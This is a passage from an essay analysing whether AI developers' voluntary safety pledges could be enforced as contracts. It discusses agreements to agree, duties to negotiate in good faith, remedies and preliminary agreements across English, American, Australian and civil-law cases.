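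A promise to agree terms later can be saved if someone else can decide them. In *Foley v Classique Coaches* (1934), a landowner sold a plot to a coach company, which promised in return to buy all its petrol from him at a price to be agreed from time to time. The arrangement worked for a while, and then the company tried to get out of it. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay a reasonable price, and that an arbitrator could set it if the two sides could not agree.

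The arbitration clause can't be the whole explanation, because the tent contract had one too. The judges in *Foley* also relied on the fact that the parties had already carried out the deal for some time, and that the company's promise to buy petrol had helped persuade the owner to sell his land. It would have been unattractive to let the company keep the land and break that promise. No signatory of an AI pledge has given anything comparable in return for it.

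A court can sometimes replace the machinery that the parties chose for settling a term, as the House of Lords did in *Sudbrook Trading Estate Ltd v Eggleton* (1982). Tenants of industrial premises in Gloucester had an option to buy the freehold. Each side was to name a valuer, the two valuers were to agree the price, and an umpire would set it if they could not. When the tenants exercised the option, the landlords refused to name a valuer. Under decisions going back to 1807, that refusal would have defeated the option, because a court would neither appoint a valuer nor force the landlords to appoint one.

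The Lords overruled those decisions. Lord Diplock pointed out that the parties had nothing left to agree. Their choice of professional valuers showed that they meant a fair and reasonable price, and the valuers were only a way of finding it. When that method failed, the court could find the price by other means. A court can do this only if the agreed method is not essential. If the parties left a question to a particular person because they wanted that person's judgment, a judge is much less likely to appoint a substitute.

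**The law can supply the missing term.** American sales law has the rule that the tent dealers wanted. Every state except Louisiana has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute on the sale of goods. Under section 2-204, a sale contract can leave terms open if the parties intended to make a contract and there is a reasonably certain basis for a remedy. Under section 2-305, if the parties leave the price to be agreed and then fail to agree, the price is whatever is reasonable at the time of delivery, unless they intended not to be bound until they had fixed the price.

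A joint promise about AI safety is not a sale of goods, so these sections don't apply to it. The tenant in *Joseph Martin* had to concede the same point about a lease. The certainty requirement in section 33 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* applies to all contracts, but under that section open terms may show that the parties had not finished bargaining. Section 204 lets a court supply a reasonable term where the parties have a contract but left out something essential. Neither section gives a judge a benchmark for safety comparable to a reasonable price in a sale of goods.

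### English law after a dispute about orange pulp

The most recent English appellate decision on the point appears to be the Court of Appeal's *KSY Juice Blends UK Limited v Citrosuco GMBH* (2025). KSY had agreed to supply Citrosuco for three years with a basic quantity of 1,200 tonnes a year of wesos, which manufacturers extract with water from leftover orange pulp. The parties fixed the price for 400 tonnes and left the other 800 "at open price to be fixed latest by December of the previous year". Citrosuco then needed less wesos than it had expected. The companies never agreed a price for the 800 tonnes in any year, and Citrosuco argued that this part of the contract was a mere agreement to agree.

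The trial judge accepted that argument, partly because wesos has no published market price. Lord Justice Zacaroli and his two colleagues reversed the decision. The companies had settled almost everything else, including the duration, the minimum quantity, the quality and the total that KSY would invoice. They also knew the trade well. Citrosuco's own expert had accepted that wesos usually sells for about 70 per cent of the price of frozen concentrated orange juice, which is publicly available. The court therefore read into the contract a term that the parties would use a reasonable or market price if they failed to agree one.

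The decision narrows the effect of the tent case. Zacaroli accepted that the parties had at first expected to agree the price, but a court could still supply a fallback. The test is whether each party remained free to agree or disagree according to its own commercial interests. If so, there is no bargain on that point, and English law does not even require the parties to negotiate in good faith (*Walford v Miles*, 1992).

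The Court of Appeal judged whether the parties had kept that freedom by looking at what they knew. If they knew, or should have known, that no objective standard was readily available, they must have meant to keep that freedom. Zacaroli's example was *Morris v Swanton Care & Community* (2018), in which one party could provide services for four years and then for whatever further period "shall reasonably be agreed". The judges in that case could find no benchmark for a reasonable period, only two sides with different interests, so the promise failed.

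Anyone relying on *KSY* should check the decision of 30 September 2025 on Citrosuco's request for permission to appeal (UK Supreme Court, 2025). Radcliffe, in a law firm's note titled *Court of Appeal Upholds Contract With Open Price Clause*, warns that the *KSY* ruling is specific to price and to that contract and its background.

### From a price to a level of risk

The judges in *KSY* were able to work out the price of orange pulp from the price of orange juice, so perhaps a judge could use a similar reference point to decide what level of AI risk is intolerable.

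Courts decide in every negligence case whether something was safe enough. British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", and since *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949) judges have applied those words by weighing the risk against the cost of reducing it. Regulators have also put figures on intolerable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should normally face, and 1 in 10,000 as the limit for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. The claimant's lawyer could fairly argue that "intolerable risk" has a meaning a court can apply.

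The same lawyer would put the developers' own safety frameworks in evidence. If all six signatories had published frameworks under which they would stop if a model gave a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, the judge could treat this shared threshold as the least that any reasonable signatory would have accepted, much as the judges in *KSY* took the figure of 70 per cent from the trade. *Hillas* offers some support for using a document that one party has yet to write as a standard, at least sometimes. Arcos itself issued the official price list in that trade, and the 1931 list did not exist when the parties signed. Technical standards and expert witnesses could fill in the detail.

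The case against is stronger for thresholds, however. A judge can find a market price from the thousands of deals other people have already made, but there is no market in tolerable risk. Experts can estimate how much a model would help a terrorist, but their expertise doesn't settle how much help is too much, which depends on who bears the danger and who benefits. The Health and Safety Executive's figures came from a public authority with long accident records, whereas AI developers have no such record for the disasters that worry them most.

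The available documents don't supply the missing terms either. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, mostly covers an organisation's procedures. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. The developers' frameworks do contain thresholds, but each company sets its own and can change them. The comparison with Arcos's price list also fails, because a seller that sets unreasonable prices loses customers, while a developer that sets loose thresholds may gain them.

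The reasoning in *KSY* further weakens the claimant's case. The companies that signed the Accord agreed to keep meeting to write safety standards, which suggests they knew no adequate standard existed. They are also rivals, and a lab with a dangerous but profitable model ready for release wants a different threshold from a lab that is a year behind. On the Court of Appeal's approach, a judge would probably infer that each company had kept its freedom to disagree.

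Other open terms in a pledge are easier to fill. When a contract has no deadline, courts regularly imply a reasonable time for performance. They could probably decide whether an auditor was independent, since accountants have had independence rules for decades. The scope of an audit is harder to settle, but a judge could at least reject an audit in which the auditor never saw the model's test results.

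### When one company sets the term alone

Under the Seoul Commitments each company chooses its own thresholds, so no later agreement is needed. The objection is instead that the promise is illusory. In *Strong v. Sheffield* (1895), a creditor persuaded his debtor's wife to guarantee a debt, and in return promised not to demand payment until he wanted his money. He waited about two years, but New York's highest court held that she owed nothing, because he had been free to demand the money the next day and so had promised nothing in return for her guarantee. A developer that promises to stop at a threshold it chooses itself seems to be in a similar position to the creditor.

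The usual reply is that a party with discretion must use it in good faith. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a California developer agreed to buy land on condition that he obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The seller backed out and called the developer's promise illusory. The California Supreme Court disagreed because the developer could not honestly claim to be dissatisfied if he had merely changed his mind. Similarly, the UCC requires a seller with the right to set the price to do so in good faith.

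English judges reach a similar result. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), a ship's engineer disappeared at sea, and his contract excluded a death benefit if, in his employer's opinion, he had caused his own death. The employer concluded that he had killed himself. The Supreme Court held that the employer could not rely on that opinion because it lacked strong enough evidence for so serious a finding. A party with this kind of discretion must act honestly and rationally and consider what is relevant.

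Suppose a developer is contractually bound by its safety framework and must stop if a model completes more than 20 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks. Its new model completes 27 per cent. The evening before launch, with no new evidence, the company raises the threshold to 30 per cent. A judge could well call that bad faith, even if the company had reserved a right to revise its approach. If the company had instead spent six months on research and honestly concluded that the tasks overstated the danger, the same change would probably stand. A 30 per cent threshold that the company had chosen carefully from the start would probably stand too, even if critics thought it reckless.

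The remedy may be modest as well. In *Dalton v. Educational Testing Service* (1995), a student's exam score had risen so sharply that the testing company suspected an impostor. The company had a contractual right to cancel doubtful scores, but it ignored the evidence he sent in. New York's highest court ordered the company to consider his evidence in good faith, but did not order it to release the score. By analogy, a court might make a developer look again at its test results but still let it decide whether to release the model.

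### Two clauses compared

Suppose that several developers have signed a contract, and that it contains this clause:

> *Clause A.* The signatories will agree thresholds for severe biological risk by 30 June 2027.

By 1 July they have held six meetings and agreed nothing. One company wants to stop at the first sign that a model helps novices, and another wants to stop only on proof that the help would make a real attack likely. In New York the clause fails, like the delicatessen's renewal clause, because it contains no formula and no signatory has accepted anyone else's decision. In England, a judge applying *KSY* would look for an objective standard that the companies could have had in mind and would probably not find one. The deadline shows when the talks failed, but the failure has no legal consequence. The contract's other promises could survive, as the fixed-price part of the wesos contract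 would have done whatever happened to the rest.

A different clause adds a standard and a decider:

> *Clause B.* The signatories will agree thresholds for severe biological risk by 30 June 2027. If they do not, a panel of three independent scientists will set them by 30 September 2027, at the level where a model would materially help a person without specialist training to make a weapon able to kill 1,000 people.

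The same dispute now ends differently because the companies have agreed in advance to accept the panel's answer, so a judge can enforce it without making a bargain for them. The word "materially" is vague, but the panel has to interpret it, and courts rarely reopen an expert's decision if the expert answered the question the parties referred.

Clause B still doesn't say who chooses the scientists. If one company blocks every candidate, the others would rely on *Sudbrook* and ask the court to appoint the panel. They would succeed if the clause required only that the three scientists be competent and independent, whoever they were. The blocking company would reply that it had agreed to be bound only by people it trusted, which would make the choice of panel an essential term. Naming an outside body to appoint the panel would avoid this dispute.

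The panel does more than the standard to make the clause certain. If the companies deleted the description of the weapon and told the panel to set whatever thresholds it thought right, the clause would probably still be certain enough, since Viscount Dunedin accepted in the tent case that parties may leave a price for someone else to settle. If they deleted the panel instead, a judge would have to decide what counts as material help while the experts disagreed. That would be harder than pricing wesos, but easier than deciding how much danger is tolerable with no agreed standard.

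A company that released a model above the panel's threshold would have broken Clause B, but damages would be a poor remedy. If the model had not yet caused harm, the other signatories might struggle to prove any loss beyond some missed sales. They would do better to ask for an injunction, a court order to withhold or withdraw the model. A judge could word the order precisely, because the panel had already set the threshold.

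## When a promise to negotiate is binding

Clause A fails because its signatories promise a result that they can reach only if they all agree. If they had instead promised to meet every month until 30 June 2027 and negotiate the thresholds in good faith, they could have kept that promise without agreeing on a threshold. A judge hearing a complaint would only have to decide whether a company had attended the meetings and honestly tried to reach agreement, and would not have to choose a threshold.

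The Accord's clause on future safety standards is most likely to be enforced if a court reads it as a promise to try to agree on those standards. Whether such a promise is binding depends heavily on which country's courts hear the case.

### The English refusal

In March 1987 Mr and Mrs Miles agreed in principle to sell their London photographic processing business and its premises to two brothers named Walford for £2 million. The deal was "subject to contract", so neither side was bound yet. Mr Miles promised by telephone to end talks with everyone else if the brothers' bank confirmed in writing that it would lend them the money. The bank did so. Less than two weeks after the call, the couple's solicitor wrote that they were selling to a company linked to their auditors. Mrs Miles later explained that they had doubted whether they and their staff would get on with Martin Walford.

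The Walford brothers thought the business was worth £3 million and sued for the £1 million difference. They argued that Mr Miles had impliedly promised to keep negotiating in good faith for as long as the couple wanted to sell. All five judges in the House of Lords rejected the claim in *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). The brothers kept only the £700 in wasted expenses that the trial judge had awarded them for misrepresentation.

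Lord Ackner thought the promise too uncertain to enforce, because a seller bound by it could not tell when he was free to walk away and a judge could not decide whether his reason for leaving was proper. The Walfords' lawyer had accepted that even an irrational reason would do if the seller honestly believed in it, so the judge would have had to work out what the seller actually believed. Lord Ackner also thought that a duty of good faith was "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position" of negotiators. They may pursue their own interests as long as they don't mislead each other, and threatening to leave is an ordinary way to get a better offer.

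In *Walford v Miles* (1992), Lord Ackner contrasted a promise to negotiate with a promise to use best endeavours, which English courts do enforce. But the endeavours must be directed at something other than agreement between the parties, such as getting an export licence. In *Little v Courage* (1994), Lord Justice Millett said that a promise to use best endeavours to agree is no more certain than a promise to agree. Six AI developers therefore could not avoid the rule in *Walford* just by promising to use best endeavours to agree safety standards.

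Lord Ackner also approved of lock-out agreements, in which someone promises not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period. Mr Miles's promise failed because it had no end date. In *Pitt v PHH Asset Management* (1993), the Court of Appeal enforced a two-week lock-out on the sale of a cottage. A judge can check whether the seller dealt with another buyer in those two weeks without assessing anyone's good faith. A developer's promise not to release a new model for 90 days while safety talks continue would be just as easy to check.

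### Criticism and exceptions

Lord Steyn, another senior English judge, called *Walford* "curious" and considered good faith in negotiation perfectly workable, according to *The Enforceability of Agreements to Negotiate in Good Faith* (O'Connor, 2010). O'Connor argues that English judges have confused a promise to agree, which leaves something unsettled, with a promise to negotiate, which already settles what the parties must do. If courts won't enforce a promise to negotiate, a company that spends heavily on preparing for talks has no protection when the other side leaves on a whim.

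The Court of Appeal came close to accepting that a promise to negotiate in good faith can be binding in *Petromec v Petroleo Brasileiro* (2005). A long, professionally drafted contract about upgrading an oil platform required the parties to negotiate certain extra costs in good faith. Lord Justice Longmore said that *Walford* did not oblige him to ignore a clause that the parties had expressly included in a finished contract. He added that a judge could estimate the result of honest talks by using the evidence to work out reasonable costs. But his remarks were not needed to decide the case, so later judges do not have to follow them.

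Later judges have been less willing to enforce promises to negotiate. In *Emagine Films Ltd v Mister Smith Entertainment Ltd & Anor*, a financier sued a film sales agent for abandoning talks. Bacon (2019) concluded from *Morris v Swanton*, the case about extending a services contract, that an express promise to negotiate is still unenforceable if it concerns an essential part of the deal. The agent honestly believed the talks could go no further, while the financier thought a deal was close. Bacon saw this as the difficulty Lord Ackner had identified, because nobody could say when the agent had become free to leave.

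Courts have been more willing to enforce promises to negotiate disputes under an existing contract. In *United Group Rail Services v Rail Corporation of New South Wales* (2009), a contract to design and build trains required senior representatives to meet and hold "genuine and good faith negotiations" over any dispute. The New South Wales Court of Appeal enforced the clause, and its president, James Allsop, did not find Lord Ackner's reasoning persuasive. An English judge, Mr Justice Teare, followed the Australian decision in *Emirates Trading Agency v Prime Mineral Exports* (2014), where the parties to an iron ore contract had promised to attempt friendly discussion before going to arbitration. He held that the promise was binding and that the parties had kept it.

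In both cases the negotiators were arguing about rights they already had, so a judge could compare their positions with the contract. The signatories of the Accord have no such rights until they write a standard. They are closer to the companies in an earlier New South Wales case, *Coal Cliff* (1991), that had promised to consult in good faith on a detailed joint venture agreement. Michael Kirby, then the court's president, accepted that some promises to negotiate are enforceable. But according to O'Connor, Kirby found this one too vague because the companies disagreed on so many points and had made little progress in three years.

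### The American approach

Lord Ackner had an American decision, *Channel Home Centers v. Grossman*, in mind when he rejected the Walfords' argument. Frank Grossman was buying a shopping mall in Pennsylvania and wanted Channel, a chain of home improvement stores, as a tenant. According to Fyock, he asked Channel for a letter of intent to help him finance the purchase. The letter described the proposed lease in detail, and Grossman promised to take the store off the market and negotiate only with Channel. Channel spent money preparing to move in, but Grossman then let the space to a competitor that offered more rent.

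In *Channel Home Centers, Division of Grace Retail Corporation v. Grossman* (Becker, 1986), a federal appeals court held that Grossman's promise to negotiate could bind him under Pennsylvania law if it met the usual requirements for a contract. The consideration was Channel's letter of intent, which Grossman could show to lenders. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide the remaining facts.

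In *Teachers Insurance v. Tribune* (1987), Judge Pierre Leval of the federal court in Manhattan set out the classification of preliminary agreements that American lawyers still use. A newspaper company had signed a letter committing it to borrow $76 million. After interest rates fell, it refused to finish negotiating the loan unless it could use an accounting treatment that the letter had not made a condition. Leval held that the company had broken a binding promise.

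He distinguished two kinds of binding preliminary agreement, which later courts named Type I and Type II. A Type I agreement is a complete bargain that still awaits a formal document. In a Type II agreement, the parties settle some major terms and promise to negotiate the rest in good faith. They don't promise to succeed, but Richter, Simmons and Weinstein explain in *Negotiation in Good Faith* that a party can't refuse to negotiate, give up without an honest attempt or insist on terms that contradict those already settled.

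A promise to negotiate can be binding even when the parties have agreed only a thin outline of the deal. When the cable company Cox settled a patent dispute with the phone company Sprint, it promised to sign a "definitive" agreement with Sprint before offering a mobile service. Sprint would be its exclusive network for 36 months, "on terms to be mutually agreed". T-Mobile then bought Sprint and made Cox an offer that Cox estimated would cost $90 million more than Verizon's. Cox chose Verizon, but a Delaware judge ordered it not to launch with any network except T-Mobile.

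Traynor (2022) wrote *Cox Communications, Inc. v. T-Mobile US, Inc* for the three of five Delaware Supreme Court judges who lifted that order. The majority held that the companies had made a Type II agreement because they had settled exclusivity and a 36-month term, although not the price. The law required them to negotiate in good faith even though the disputed sentence did not mention it. Traynor stressed that two honest negotiators may still fail to make a deal, in which case Cox could go elsewhere. The trial court then had to decide whether Cox had negotiated in good faith. In February 2023 a judge allowed T-Mobile's accusations of bad faith to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *T-Mobile's Claims That Cox Breached Contract Proceed in Delaware* (2023).

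### A smallpox drug and a "non-binding" term sheet

The most expensive case of a broken promise to negotiate involved SIGA, a small American company that was developing a smallpox drug. By late 2005 it was running out of money. It negotiated with PharmAthene, another biodefence company, and in January 2006 they completed a term sheet, a short summary of the main terms of a planned deal. Its footer read "Non Binding Terms". PharmAthene would get an exclusive worldwide licence to the drug and would pay $6 million in licence fees, up to $10 million more as the drug met certain milestones, and royalties of 8 to 12 per cent on sales.

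The companies then decided to discuss a merger. In March 2006 PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million to keep it going. In the loan contract, both companies promised that if the merger fell through they would negotiate a licence in good faith, "in accordance with the terms" of the term sheet. They repeated this promise in the merger agreement that June, and attached the term sheet to both contracts (Seitz 2015, *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc*).

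The day after SIGA signed the merger agreement, its chief scientist heard that the drug had won a $5.4 million government grant. "It is a damn shame we had to merge," the finance chief replied. More government money and excellent test results followed. When the deadline for completing the merger passed, SIGA ended the agreement. By late November it privately valued the drug at $3 billion to $5.6 billion.

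SIGA still had to negotiate the licence. It proposed a deal that raised PharmAthene's payments from $16 million to $335 million, according to Quimbee's *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc.* SIGA's lawyer wrote that the two companies would have "nothing more to talk about" if PharmAthene insisted that the term sheet was binding. PharmAthene sued about a week later.

SIGA's lawyers pointed to the footer. Potter Anderson's *PharmAthene, Inc. v. SIGA Technologies, Inc* reports that the trial judge relied on it when he held that the term sheet was not itself a licence. But PharmAthene was also suing on the loan contract and the merger agreement, which were binding and made the term sheet the outline for the talks. SIGA could ask for changes, and PharmAthene was willing to consider a 50–50 profit split, but the drug's increased value did not entitle SIGA to demand a wholly different deal.

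The same thing could happen to the Accord. Suppose its six signatories set up a standards body and sign a membership contract in which they promise to negotiate in good faith "in accordance with the Accord". The Accord might still be voluntary, but a judge could use its four layers to decide whether a member had kept that promise.

### How much the broken promise was worth

In 2013 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding of bad faith and set a new rule on damages. If a trial judge finds that the parties would have reached a deal if one side had not acted in bad faith, the other side can claim expectation damages for the lost deal. It must still prove its loss with reasonable certainty.

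The trial judge had rejected a lump sum as too speculative, but the Supreme Court told him to reconsider damages. PharmAthene's expert had put the company's loss at $1.07 billion. The judge reduced this to $113 million by removing foreign sales and later repeat purchases, halving the expected military sales and moving the first sales from 2008 to 2010.

The Supreme Court upheld the award in 2015. Seitz explained that PharmAthene had to prove with reasonable certainty that it would have made some profit, but could estimate the amount. If SIGA's bad faith had made a figure uncertain, the judge could resolve the doubt against SIGA. SIGA had also walked away from the licence because it expected the drug to earn billions, which weakened any argument that the profits were speculative. The judgment totalled $195 million, and SIGA was by then bankrupt (Chiappardi, 2015, *Del. Justices Uphold $195M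 Award To PharmAthene*).

Justice Karen Valihura dissented on damages. She wrote that courts ordinarily award only reliance damages when someone breaks a preliminary agreement, because the profits from an unfinished deal are too hard to prove. The trial judge had called the lost profits speculative in 2011 and had since received little new evidence apart from a later government contract to buy the drug. In her view, the majority had used SIGA's wrongdoing to lower the standard of proof until speculation was enough. The majority replied that reliance damages would have been no remedy at all for what SIGA had done.

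The dissent describes the usual American rule more accurately, but the majority had more evidence to rely on than most broken negotiations leave. The term sheet set out the fees and royalties, the US government was an obvious buyer for the drug, and the trial judge had found that the parties would have agreed a licence if they had negotiated honestly.

California is stricter about damages. In *Copeland v. Baskin Robbins* (2002), Copeland agreed to buy an ice cream factory from Baskin Robbins on the understanding that the company would buy ice cream from him for three years. Baskin Robbins broke off talks before they had settled the price and other terms of those purchases. The California Court of Appeal accepted that a promise to negotiate is enforceable but allowed only reliance damages, which cover losses from relying on the promise. Copeland recovered nothing because he had asked for lost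 profits instead.

Richter and colleagues also describe New York as more cautious than Delaware about lost profits. Five of the Accord's signatories are headquartered in California, so the California rule might well apply to them. Incorporating in Delaware does not bring all of a company's contracts under Delaware law.

### Duties in civil-law countries

Some developers that signed the Seoul Commitments come from countries outside the common law, including France, South Korea and China. Civil-law countries often require negotiators to act in good faith even if they have made no promise to negotiate.

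Article 1112 of the French Civil Code leaves people free to begin and break off negotiations, but requires good faith throughout. Someone who breaks this duty must pay for the harm, but not for the profit expected from the failed contract or the lost chance of earning it. In the *Manoukian* case (2003), the owners of a company kept negotiating with a buyer while they sold their shares to someone else. France's highest court for private disputes let the buyer recover its expenses but not its lost profit. The Walfords, in a rather similar position, also recovered their expenses, but under the law on misrepresentation.

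In Germany, sections 311 and 241 of the Civil Code require negotiators to respect each other's interests as soon as contract negotiations begin. A negotiator is normally allowed to break off, but may be liable for leading the other side to think that a contract was certain and then leaving without good reason. Here too, courts usually award compensation for wasted expenditure. Article 500 of China's Civil Code makes people liable for losses they cause by pretending to negotiate, which could matter to a company such as Zhipu.

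The UNIDROIT Principles, model rules that businesses can adopt for international contracts, take a similar approach. Under Article 2.1.15, nobody is liable merely for failing to agree, but a party that negotiates with no intention of reaching agreement must pay for the losses it causes. Article 2.1.14 goes further than the English rule on agreements to agree by letting a contract survive the parties' failure to settle an open term, if they meant to make a contract and there is another reasonable way to decide that term.

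These rules add little legal force to the Seoul Commitments, because each company chooses its own thresholds and has nobody to negotiate with. They would matter more if developers from these countries joined talks on a common standard. Even then, a company could object that it was discussing best practices, not negotiating a contract.

### What the Accord's signatories would have to do

Even if the six companies' promise to meet and write safety standards is a contract, an English judge would probably refuse to enforce a duty to negotiate. An American judge would next check whether the companies had agreed on an outline of the standards.

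The Accord's four layers of control seem to provide one, and they are arguably more detailed than anything Cox and Sprint had settled. But Cox and Sprint were supposed to end up with a single contract, whereas the Accord's signatories are to keep revising their standards as AI improves. The Accord's outline also covers who checks the models, but not how safe the models must be.

A judge could therefore recognise that some proposals contradict the outline. A company that refused to discuss any standard unless the others dropped external auditors would be behaving rather like SIGA. But nothing in the published accounts of the Accord would rule out a company accepting auditors and wanting them to approve a model with a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe.

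Never attending is the easiest breach to prove, because a company that misses every meeting for a year has broken its promise whatever its motives. Even an English judge might enforce the attendance part of the clause, because attending a meeting is a definite act. Sending a junior employee with no authority to agree to anything would count as attendance, but an American judge could treat it as a sham.

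If a company attends but blocks every proposal, the judge has to ask why. If it rejects ten drafts in a row but explains its technical objections and offers two drafts of its own, it has probably negotiated in good faith. But if it does all this and its head of policy has written to a colleague, "Keep them talking until we launch," the message shows that the company never meant to agree. SIGA's internal emails damaged its case in a similar way.

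A party that honestly disagrees does not breach the duty to negotiate in good faith, even if its reasons are self-interested. Cox was entitled to take the $90 million into account. A developer could likewise reject a proposed threshold because it would delay a profitable model by a year, as long as the developer was still looking for a standard it could accept. The duty protects the other parties from sham negotiations, but it does not require anyone to put public safety first.

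### What a rival lab could recover

Suppose that Lab A and Lab B are two of the six signatories, and that Lab B sent the message about keeping the others talking. The figures are invented. Lab A has spent $5 million on the talks, mostly on researchers who designed and ran tests for the proposed standard. It spent $500,000 of that before anyone signed the Accord, so it cannot have been relying on Lab B's promise. Another $1 million went on tests that Lab A can still use on its own models. That leaves $3.5 million in reliance damages, less anything Lab A spent after it realised that Lab B was not serious.

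Lab A also claims $60 million in lost profit, because customers would have paid more for a model that met a common standard. Under the Delaware rule, it must first show that the talks would have succeeded if Lab B had been honest. SIGA and PharmAthene needed only each other's agreement, but Lab A must prove that the other four companies would have agreed as well. If one of them had honest objections that it would never have dropped, the talks would have failed even without Lab B's bad faith.

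Even if Lab A proves that all six would have agreed, it must still show that the standard would have increased its profit. PharmAthene's lawyers could start their estimate from the fees and royalties in the term sheet, but Lab A has no such figures, and a strict standard might have delayed its own best model and cost it $80 million. Delaware judges accept a rough estimate of lost profit only after the claimant proves that it would have made some profit. Lab A would probably fail to prove this, and in California it could not claim lost profit at all.

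Lab A might prefer an order making Lab B negotiate properly, but judges dislike supervising talks. The trial judge in the SIGA case refused to give such an order for that reason, and the first judge in the Cox case said she would have refused one too.

Suppose that Lab B releases its model without a common standard, and criminals use it to shut down a group of hospitals, causing $200 million of harm. Lab A can't recover the $200 million because it did not suffer the loss. The hospitals were not parties to the talks, and even if they had been, they would have to prove that a common standard would have kept the model off the market. Under contract law, Lab B would owe at most about $3.5 million. Richter and colleagues point out that SIGA, too, would have been far better off breaking its promise than keeping it if the court had awarded only reliance damages.

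## When a promise to adopt a formal agreement already binds

SIGA and PharmAthene still had to negotiate a licence when they fell out. In other disputes, the parties have finished negotiating and lack only the formal document when one of them changes its mind. That party argues that it did not intend to be bound until the document was in place, and the other replies that they already had a deal and the document was only a formality.

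If the parties already had a deal when they promised to sign a formal agreement, a court can enforce the deal itself, not just a duty to keep negotiating. AI developers could put themselves in this position by settling the text of a safety code and promising to sign it later.

### Four ways to leave the document until later

In December 1951 Violet Cameron, a widow in Western Australia, signed a short memorandum agreeing to sell her farm to Norman Masters and his wife for £17,500. The buyers paid her agent a £1,750 deposit. Mr Masters altered the farmhouse, sowed seed and put up a tank, while Mrs Cameron sold her sheep and bought a house in Perth. Then the buyers ran into financial trouble and pulled out.

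In *Masters v. Cameron* (1954), a memorandum for the sale of land identified the parties, the land, the price and the date of possession. But it made the sale depend on "the preparation of a formal contract" that Mrs Cameron's solicitors would accept. The High Court of Australia held that because of this wording, neither side had yet made a contract. The solicitors could add whatever they fairly thought appropriate, so nobody knew the final terms. The buyers got back what remained of the deposit after the agent's legal costs.

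The judges divided such cases into three classes. Sprintlaw's *Masters v Cameron understanding binding contracts in Australia* notes that later Australian courts recognised a fourth. The usual authority for the fourth class is *Baulkham Hills Private Hospital v GR Securities* (1986).

| Class | When the agreement binds | What the later document does |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | At once | Restates the same terms more fully or precisely |
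| **Second** | At once, but some duties wait for the document | Triggers those duties |
| **Third** | Only when the parties sign the document | Creates the contract |
| **Fourth** | At once | Replaces the first contract, adding any terms that both sides accept |

Mrs Cameron's sale belonged to the third class. The judges' example of the second was *Niesmann v Collingridge* (1921), in which a buyer of land had to pay "on the signing of the contract". The court decided that the contract was already binding, even though payment was not due until signing. Each side had therefore promised to sign, and a judge could order them to do it.

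### The American test

The nearest American equivalent of the first class is the Type I agreement. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, calls it a "fully binding preliminary agreement". Under the court's decision in *Adjustrite Systems Inc v. Gab Business Services Inc* (1998), the parties must have agreed on every point that needs negotiating, including whether to be bound. Either side can then demand performance even if they never produce the formal document. Under a Type II agreement, either side can demand only honest negotiation.

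Section 27 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* contains the same principle. If people have agreed on enough to make a contract, planning to write it up later does not prevent the contract from forming, although the circumstances may show that they were still only negotiating. A private reservation does not prevent it either. LexisNexis' *Drafting advice avoiding accidental contracting* explains that courts generally find a contract unless one side knew, or had reason to know, that the other did not intend to be bound until the agreement was written up.

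The Second Circuit's *Winston v. Mediafare Entertainment Corporation* (1986) lists four factors for deciding whether the parties meant to wait:

1. whether anyone expressly reserved the right not to be bound without a written document;
2. whether anyone has partly performed the contract;
3. whether the parties have agreed all the terms;
4. whether people usually put this kind of contract in writing.

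Mary Ellen Winston had sued for a finder's fee, and the lawyers orally agreed to settle for $62,500. They then exchanged four drafts. The defendants signed the third, but Winston did not accept it, and they pulled out after receiving the fourth. Winston's lawyer moved the defendants' signature page from the third draft to the fourth and declared the deal binding.

The Second Circuit held that the parties had no contract. Their lawyers had written of holding a cheque until both sides had signed, neither side had performed any of the proposed terms, and they had kept changing the text. The judges refused to decide afterwards that the remaining changes were too minor to matter, because parties who want a document that satisfies them in every respect are entitled to wait for one.

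A signature on the preliminary document may not be enough either. In *Adjustrite*, a company signed a two-page paper to buy software for assessing car damage for $950,000 and to employ its two developers for five years. The developers started work, but the company withdrew and fired them. The trial judge had no doubt that the company's chief executive had thought he had a deal. The developers still lost, because the paper was worded as a "proposal", made most of the price payable on a later sales contract, and left open what would happen to a licence the software depended on.

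### Texaco v. Pennzoil

At the start of 1984, the oil company Pennzoil made a plan with Getty Oil's two main shareholders, a family trust and the J. Paul Getty Museum, to buy out the other shareholders. Getty Oil's board approved a price on 3 January. The next day the parties announced an "agreement in principle", subject to a definitive merger agreement. While lawyers were still drafting that agreement, Texaco offered more money, and within days the Getty side agreed to sell to Texaco instead.

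Pennzoil sued Texaco for inducing the Getty side to break a contract, so it first had to prove that a contract existed. The jury found that the Getty side had intended to bind itself at the end of the board meeting. In *Texaco, Inc. v. Pennzoil, Co* (1987), the Texas Court of Appeals applied New York law, including the factors in *Winston*, and upheld that finding.

The announcement supported both sides, since it described the terms as settled but also mentioned the definitive agreement. The parties had done little to perform the deal, but only a few days had passed. The judges accepted that the jury could treat the unfinished points as details. They also accepted that people would normally want a signed document for so large a deal, but the trust and the museum had signed a memorandum and the board had approved the deal at a higher price.

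The Getty side's second thoughts did not help Texaco, because nobody had told Pennzoil about them. According to a law review comment, *Pennzoil v. Texaco* (1988), the museum's lawyer told an associate on 5 January not to meet Pennzoil's lawyers and to say that her side wasn't ready to discuss the final document.

The jury awarded Pennzoil $7.53 billion in compensation and $3 billion in punitive damages, according to UTCLE, a legal education programme. The deal would have given Pennzoil about 1.008 billion barrels of oil reserves for $7.47 a barrel less than the cost of finding the same amount itself, and the compensation equalled that total saving. The appeal judges cut the punitive damages to $1 billion, and the companies eventually settled for $3 billion.

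A Texas court opinion later called the deal a "$10.53 billion handshake". The precedent is narrower than that nickname suggests, because the appeal judges decided only that the jury had enough evidence for its finding, and another jury could have found the opposite on the same facts. The case does establish that a deal described as an "agreement in principle" can still be binding.

### RTS v Müller

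In 2005 the dairy company Müller hired RTS to supply automated equipment for repacking its products for £1,682,000. RTS began work under a temporary letter of intent while lawyers negotiated the full contract. Under clause 48 of the draft, the contract would not take effect until both parties had signed and exchanged copies.

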